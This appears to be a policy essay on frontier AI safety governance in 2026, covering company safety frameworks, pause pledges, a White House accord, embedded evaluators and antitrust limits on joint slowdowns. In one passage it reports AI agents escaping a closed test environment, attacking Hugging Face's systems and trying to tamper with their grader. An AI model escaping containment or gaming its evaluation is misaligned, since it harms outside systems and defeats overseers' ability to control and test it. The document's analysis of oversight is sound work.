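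Anthropic also added two public documents, a Frontier Safety Roadmap and a recurring Risk Report. The roadmap sets goals for security and other safeguards. Anthropic will grade its own progress on these goals but does not treat them as firm commitments. In April 2026 it reported that it had launched ambitious security research projects, which was one of the early goals. The Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe the dangers of Anthropic's models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. They also cover models used only internally if those pose significant extra risks.

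If Anthropic relies on the argument that rivals have already created most of the danger, it has to explain the comparison in the report, describe what it has done to press for regulation, and get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Williams and Freund consider the reports an advance because no other leading company explains its decisions in such a structured way. But Anthropic still sets its own goals and decides what to leave out of the public version. Outside review is required only if a report covers an extremely capable model and omits information readers need to judge the risk.

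The remaining promises to pause depend on conditions that may rarely hold. Anthropic promises to delay development and release if it has built, or is about to build, an extremely capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A company three months ahead could therefore pause for about three months at most.

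The other promise applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay its own work until its safeguards match theirs. A single competitor that falls short releases Anthropic from this obligation. If there were five competitors and each had an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, all five would meet it only about 33% of the time. If every company made the same promise, each could also wait indefinitely for proof that the others had contained the risk before doing so itself.

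Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a rival adopts, if it can do so at similar cost. It won't necessarily pause while it catches up.

Four revisions followed between April and July 2026. Version 3.1 made clear that Anthropic remained free to pause in cases the policy did not cover, and the text now includes a statement that the company would "strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic could honour that statement by considering a pause and deciding against it.

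Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, so the company's reports rely somewhat less on its own judgement. Version 3.4 required the company to share the complete reports with at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic said some details were too sensitive to share widely in a growing company. But staff who can compare the full report with the public one are among the few people who can notice a misleading omission.

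The July revision also changed the definition of an extremely capable model, on which both conditional promises to pause depend. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or is about to, and automated research is a plausible cause. Anthropic specified that steady progress would not meet the second test, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI. AI could therefore be doing much of the company's research before either promise applied.

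### How other companies treat their rivals' conduct

OpenAI added its own clause on rivals in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", the company wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

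OpenAI's conditions are stricter in one respect than those in Anthropic's second version, which set no limit on how far the company could lower its safeguards. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions, and it is easy to be more protective than a rival with no safeguards. The test of overall risk also does not prevent risk from rising gradually, as in the earlier example, where each company's contribution looked small.

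OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting this framework, so the clause came up for revision just as the dangers it was written for were becoming real. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company had determined that its forthcoming Astra system might have reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

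Google DeepMind's position is less explicit. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary of the policy, reports that the company considers its security measures fully effective only if the rest of the industry adopts them too. This is a reasonable point about theft, since a thief who cannot steal one company's model may steal another's. It does not by itself entitle Google DeepMind to weaken its security, but the company could cite it as a reason for doing so. The company must also approve a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level, before making a model generally available.

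In its March 2025 policy, Meta accounted for rivals by excluding models that only matched the most capable ones. A company with such a rule needs no escape clause, because once a rival has released a dangerous model, the policy doesn't cover the company's own equally dangerous model. Meta has since published a more detailed framework.

Laws that punish companies for breaking their own frameworks may not cover promises to pause. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) described its older policy as the foundation and said it includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate document for legal compliance. If California treats only these documents as the frameworks that companies must follow, a company could break a promise in its voluntary policy without risking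 a fine.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, regularly asks outside experts to grade AI companies. For its July 2026 *AI Safety Index*, seven reviewers assessed nine companies using 37 indicators. The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making the pledges depend on competitors. Reviewers described this as a "moving goalpost".

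Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic ranked first of nine companies with a C+ overall, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. The best grade for safety frameworks was a B-. The best grade for existential safety, which concerns preparation for the most extreme dangers, was a D+, and six companies failed in that category.

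The institute itself advocates pausing. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Its index recommends that Anthropic reverse the February change and that Google DeepMind reverse its own "backsliding on pause commitments". The reviewers graded independently of the institute, but the grades depend on their judgement and on how each weighed the evidence. The finding about pledges depends less on judgement, at least for Anthropic, because anyone can compare the old and new texts.

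One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, accuses companies of planning to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe. Karnofsky rejects that reading of Anthropic's change. He says the company has removed its advance commitment to pause but has not decided to go ahead whatever the risk. He adds that he would not want it to proceed with a high-risk system if an industry-wide pause looked possible.

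Much then depends on who makes the decision when a dangerous model is ready. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide, but the board and the trust must also approve if the case relies heavily on rivals' conduct. The index recommends removing OpenAI leaders' power to overrule the company's safety advisory group. It also found that outsiders cannot tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

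## The 2026 White House accord and proposals to slow AI together

In the second half of 2026, the heads of several AI companies said publicly that their industry was moving too fast and that they needed help to slow it down. Six companies also signed new safety promises at the White House, though these did not cover speed. Anthropic then slowed down slightly on its own.

### From a staff letter to a White House accord

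According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In July, OpenAI lost control of a test when about 1,200 AI agents, most of them running an unreleased OpenAI model, escaped from a closed environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's computers. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that the agents also sent each other more than 70,000 messages and tried to tamper with the system that graded them. OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards.

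By the end of that month, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reported that critics wondered why an industry would ask Washington to stop work that it could stop itself. The usual answer is that a company that stops alone mostly gives up its place to a rival. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading advocate of fast progress, said the industry might have to pace itself, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

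On 12 September, Amodei (2026) published a fuller plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, as badly behaved as the one in July, could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He had seen little point in a slowdown in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Now he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

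Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies let outside evaluators work inside them. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development. Finally, their governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Altman and Elon Musk, who founded xAI, endorsed the essay the same day. Musk posted "Dario is right", and Altman promised that OpenAI would also take in evaluators (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind saw it as the "right path forward" (Sharma, 2026, *From AI race to AI brakes*).

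President Trump opposed a slowdown. Kumari quotes him in *US AI accord* as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." On 29 September he and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's new name for AI.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model, and he outlined a law that would slow all AI developers. He still considered a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

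### Four layers and no penalties

The accord is about 300 words long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its main terms, under which each company that trains and deploys frontier models should do the following:

- Monitor its models' abilities and alignment (how far they behave as intended) during training and use, and make sure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
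- Give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls.
- Appoint an independent committee of the board to oversee the work and receive reports from the teams and the auditors.

Infosecurity Magazine notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. As Kumari points out, there is no common auditor or standard testing method, so a company can look for an auditor who asks easy questions.

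Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed the White House commitments of 2023.

The accord contained no dates. The companies agreed on some when they met officials on 3 December, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The table follows the fuller list in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and its last column shows what each promise leaves open.

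| Deadline | Promise | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can stop a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What the auditor may see, and when the audit must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | How soon the controls must work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the standards are |
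| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to convene an independent committee of directors, which will check whether the company has complied | Whether the meeting takes place |

The companies will probably meet most of these deadlines, because hiring an auditor costs little and missing a date is embarrassing. Most of them met the deadline set in Seoul. AI Central's critical blog post *Incumbent Advantage* argues that every signatory already had all four layers. That may overstate the case, since seven of the 12 companies with safety frameworks did not mention internal audits in them. But the accord does resemble the oil industry's pre-Deepwater Horizon standards, which almost every operator could already meet.

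Several layers of checking help only if they work independently. Suppose an internal team misses 30% of serious faults, and an auditor who examines the models directly also misses 30%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 9% of faults get past both. But an auditor who only reads the team's reports will miss nearly everything the team missed, so close to 30% will still get through. The board committee can order changes, but it relies on the others to report faults and will seldom find one itself.

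### What could enforce the accord

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) cannot punish a company just for breaking a voluntary promise, but it can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a public promise can mislead people if the company is not doing what it claims. The FTC would have a simple case against a company that advertised an independent audit but had never hired an auditor. It would struggle with a company that had only said it would "aim" to hold a meeting, and AI Central notes that the accord uses "should" throughout.

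On 30 September, the day after the signing, the FTC disclosed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others. AI Central describes the probe as an inquiry into how the companies contained their agents and what they disclosed about incidents. CBS News reported in October that the commission had subpoenaed both OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and the company warned that the probe could bring significant costs and change how it designs models, according to Axios. The probe began before the accord, so it concerns earlier conduct, but a company that now makes a false claim about its audits knows that the FTC is already investigating AI companies.

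This kind of enforcement protects outsiders only indirectly. A hospital whose computers are attacked by an AI agent may never have bought anything from the agent's developer or read its promises. A company can also avoid enforcement by promising less, a weakness shared by California's law on safety frameworks.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice-chair of the task force that follows up the accord. Trump announced the task force on 4 October (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026), and it must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). The report is therefore due at the beginning of February, just after the last of the deadlines. Ferguson will know better than most officials whether the companies have kept their word, but he may be reluctant to bring a case that would make the president's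 accord look like a failure.

Investors could enforce some promises. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. But shareholders sue over their own losses, so they would have no complaint about a broken safety promise that raised profits.

The strongest pressure may come from the next Congress. The accord acknowledges that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats take control of both houses in January and that their leaders want a bill on AI, which the White House may resist. In the model of pre-emption described earlier, companies would offer more as a law became more likely. AI Central suspects that the companies instead plan to write easy rules now and have Congress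 later make them compulsory for smaller developers that lack auditors and board committees. The companies asked for tougher rules than these in September, which is some evidence against that suspicion, though asking for a law is much easier than obeying one.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company with much the same access as an employee. Amodei wants such evaluators to check whether a company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished products. He compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and considers them the key to verifying any promise about pace. According to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals and has since begun working with evaluators.

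An ordinary outside test covers a model that a company has chosen to hand over, usually shortly before release. By then the company may have been using it internally for months. In the earlier example from Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that sped up in secret gained half a year's lead because its rival took a year to notice. If an evaluator alerted the rival after one month, the lead would be about two weeks, which may be too short to make cheating worthwhile.

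Inside access has already produced information that outsiders could not have worked out from Anthropic's products. The company invited METR to review its internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably with much help from AI, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI. This finding was unflattering to a company calling for a slowdown, so METR seems to have had some freedom in what it published.

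Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks the evaluators have so far had less access than an employee has. Unlike nuclear utilities, which had few trade secrets, AI companies have secrets to protect even when they have nothing to hide about safety, and this makes full access expensive and annoying for them.

Evaluators also need to be independent of the company they evaluate. Under the accord, a signatory picks its own auditor and can presumably dismiss it, so a firm that wants to be hired again has reason to be lenient. Anthropic has proposed rules to prevent this "evaluator shopping". According to The Decoder, each large developer would need at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it, under a system that rates evaluators and assigns them to companies.

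The response to an evaluator's finding matters as much as the finding itself. When managers at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant ignored outside engineers' complaints, the engineers could turn to a regulator with the power to close the plant. No American agency has comparable power over AI training, so an evaluator whom managers ignored could inform the public or the FTC but could not get the training stopped. The FTC's probe could also make evaluators less useful. AI Central reports that the commission also plans to compel testimony from METR, and a company may show an evaluator less if it expects the evaluator to testify about it under oath.

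### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January. It wanted at least six more weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. In February, the company had dropped its promise to pause alone, so its policy seems not to have required the delay. Amodei said no incident had prompted it.

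Anthropic also moved several dozen technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 others to follow, and began requiring tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, according to Mynavi News' Japanese report *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It has stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it gets better at flagging misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research that makes later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and the company decides which research qualifies.

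Amodei called the six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, the delay would use up almost half of that lead.

Nobody outside the company can confirm this delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that no outsider saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic had also already told investors about a delay of more than a month, listing it among the risks to the business in its share prospectus of 26 October. The post accepts that the company probably did postpone something, because lying in a prospectus is legally dangerous. But Anthropic released new models in September and on 9 November, so the delay did not affect what it was selling at the time.

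Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but index funds also had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. They may have judged that six weeks would cost the company little, or that a reputation for caution was worth more.

Rivals do not appear to have matched the delay so far. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Those releases came before Anthropic's announcement but after Hassabis had praised the September essay. OpenAI had slowed down in the summer because of its own accident. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that such temporary changes were a good first step, and asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions.

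When only one company waits, a dangerous ability may arrive almost as soon as if no one had waited. Suppose Anthropic would have built the first model with such an ability on day 100, and a rival would have done so on day 103. If Anthropic alone waits 42 days, the rival gets there first and the ability arrives three days later. If both wait 42 days, the ability arrives 42 days later and Anthropic keeps its three-day lead.

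The delay could still do some good. Better security might prevent the theft of a dangerous model, whenever it arrives. Amodei also believes that careful practices spread because other companies copy them to attract staff. He says he has seen this happen when recruits told the companies they had turned down why they preferred Anthropic. OpenAI's promise to take in evaluators, made on the day of his September essay, fits that account, though inviting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than falling six weeks behind.

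### Why a pact to slow down may be illegal

If one company's restraint can achieve so little, AI companies could agree to slow down together, but in the United States that might break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a federal competition law, bans agreements between firms "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause as an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

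Safety is a weak defence even if a court agrees to weigh the arguments. A society of professional engineers had an ethical rule against competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected that argument as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition gives better results, so an industry could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition was too dangerous in its field.

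AI companies would make much the same argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to them, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not party to any sale. That distinction has limits, since a badly designed bridge also endangers people who never hired the engineer.

The companies' legal risk depends on the design of the pause. The table follows Felstead's ranking of several versions, most of which come from a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to pause work on models that fail tests for dangerous abilities.

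| Arrangement | Legal risk | Practical difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone whether to pause, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals may carry on |
| Each company makes a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses | Lower than for a formal pact, but one company's failed test still holds back the others' products | The companies must trust one auditor with their secrets |
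| The companies formally promise each other to pause | High, since a court may condemn the pact without hearing its reasons | The companies may be afraid to sign |
| A law requires every developer to stop at set thresholds | Little, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Congress has to pass it |

A written commitment, a duty to notify rivals, inspections and penalties for cheating would help a safety pact hold, but they would also be good evidence against its members, because they would help prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. Cartels normally try to hide such things, while a safety pact needs them in the open so that members and outsiders can see who is complying.

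The companies also could not safely punish a rival that refused to join. The accord's signatories include companies that sell chips and rent out computing power, and they might be tempted to cut off a developer that races ahead. Each can generally choose its own customers, but if several agreed to refuse the same one, they would risk violating the ban on joint boycotts. Lenox noted that this ban already leaves trade associations with few penalties beyond expulsion.

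A federal promise not to prosecute would remove only part of the legal risk. Customers could still sue over an unlawful agreement and collect three times their losses, so members of a pact that cost customers $1 billion could owe $3 billion. State attorneys general can also sue, whatever federal officials decide. State officials put considerable pressure on the banks in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, even though no court had ruled against the alliance.

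Sharing safety information carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing on how fast to develop AI. If one company tells others how it spots customers trying to make a weapon, nobody produces less, and all of them may be able to release safer models. But if the same companies agree not to train a larger model before June, they are limiting output. American courts drew this line in the carmakers' case over smog controls, where the settlement banned joint delay and a later version of the order allowed joint research while keeping that ban.

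The accord commits its signatories to meet regularly to set safety standards and share best practices, but some of these discussions could also affect when companies release their models. A common testing standard might add a month to everyone's release schedule, and a company that explained at a meeting when its next model would be ready for tests would give rivals the information they would need to coordinate. Holland & Knight advises that existing antitrust protections, such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, cover such cooperation only partly.

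### Exemption, guidance or a law

In his September essay, Amodei asked for a waiver that would let competing AI companies discuss joint limits on the pace of AI development, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Companies then approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption from antitrust liability, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

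There is a reasonable case for Congress to give legal protection to companies that slow AI development together. A company that slows down alone may give the public very little extra time, and lawyers will hesitate to approve a joint slowdown that could lead to years of litigation. Companies may also avoid lawful cooperation if they cannot tell what the law allows. Unlike a federal agency's assurances, an act of Congress could protect them from private lawsuits and from action by state officials.

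According to Koenig's headline, the administration replied that the companies were "moat-digging", or building a barrier against competitors. Ferguson has made the same accusation in public, according to AI Central. Outside the administration, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, although they too offer a way to structure talks on safety. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made a related complaint about Amodei's proposed law. He wrote that rules designed for companies with large legal teams let those companies shut everyone else out.

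These critics are right that a slowdown could be profitable. If five companies each delay a $5 billion training run by a year, they defer $25 billion in spending and can keep selling their existing models without fear that a better one will take their customers. This financial benefit would make the pact easier to keep than most safety pledges, but also hard to distinguish from ordinary collusion, such as the carmakers' pacts over pollution.

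Some proposals would create more of a "moat" around leading companies than others. Requiring auditors and board committees burdens small companies most, because they have less revenue to pay for them. Limiting the most capable models restricts the leaders and gives followers time to catch up, unless the limit also binds the followers. Officials could therefore reduce the danger by exempting only agreements that apply above a high level of capability, last for a fixed time and leave prices alone.

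The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of competition experts whether AI companies need an antitrust exemption and published their anonymous answers in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an exemption but thought that guidance from federal agencies would help. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which explains whether the department would challenge a planned agreement. One respondent warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

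Another respondent, citing the engineers' case, objected to letting agencies trade competition against safety at all. The respondent argued that agencies have no special knowledge of AI risk, and that once they accept one social goal as an excuse for a restraint, other industries will offer their own. Congress should therefore decide how dangerous AI is, and competition officials should keep protecting competition. The Chamber did not report how many experts it asked, so the answers show which arguments specialists find persuasive but are a poor guide to how common each opinion is.

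Guidance would probably be enough for sharing incident reports or agreeing on test methods. It would help much less with a pact on the pace of AI development, because private plaintiffs could still sue and a court could still treat the pact as a limit on output. Felstead favours guidance and a narrow mechanism for cooperation on safety, and opposes any general exemption from competition law. He considers a statute the cleanest solution.

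Amodei now asks for a statute. His outline would require companies to assess the risks of new models before training them or using them internally, submit to tests and audits by the government or firms it licenses, and host evaluators. They would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, compared with the 14 days Anthropic is trying on its own. Officials could block the training or use of a model whose safeguards did not match its abilities. thezvi quotes Amodei as writing that no one should trust self-regulation by big technology companies as a "complete solution".

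Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing makes serious harm more likely but objects to letting the competing companies set the pace. He notes that Anthropic was winning when it made its proposal. A law would partly address this objection, because legislators can hear from people who might be harmed and companies cannot quietly rewrite a statute. How far it did so would still depend on how much of it the companies drafted.

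American law also covers only some of the competitors. An exemption from the Sherman Act would not bind the European Commission, which fined German carmakers solely for agreeing to hold back a technology. It would not slow Chinese developers either. If they are 6 to 12 months behind, American companies could slow down by about that much before losing their lead, unless export controls also slowed China or the two governments reached an agreement. Amodei wants both the controls and an agreement. The two countries have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is a much weaker measure than inspecting each other's training runs.
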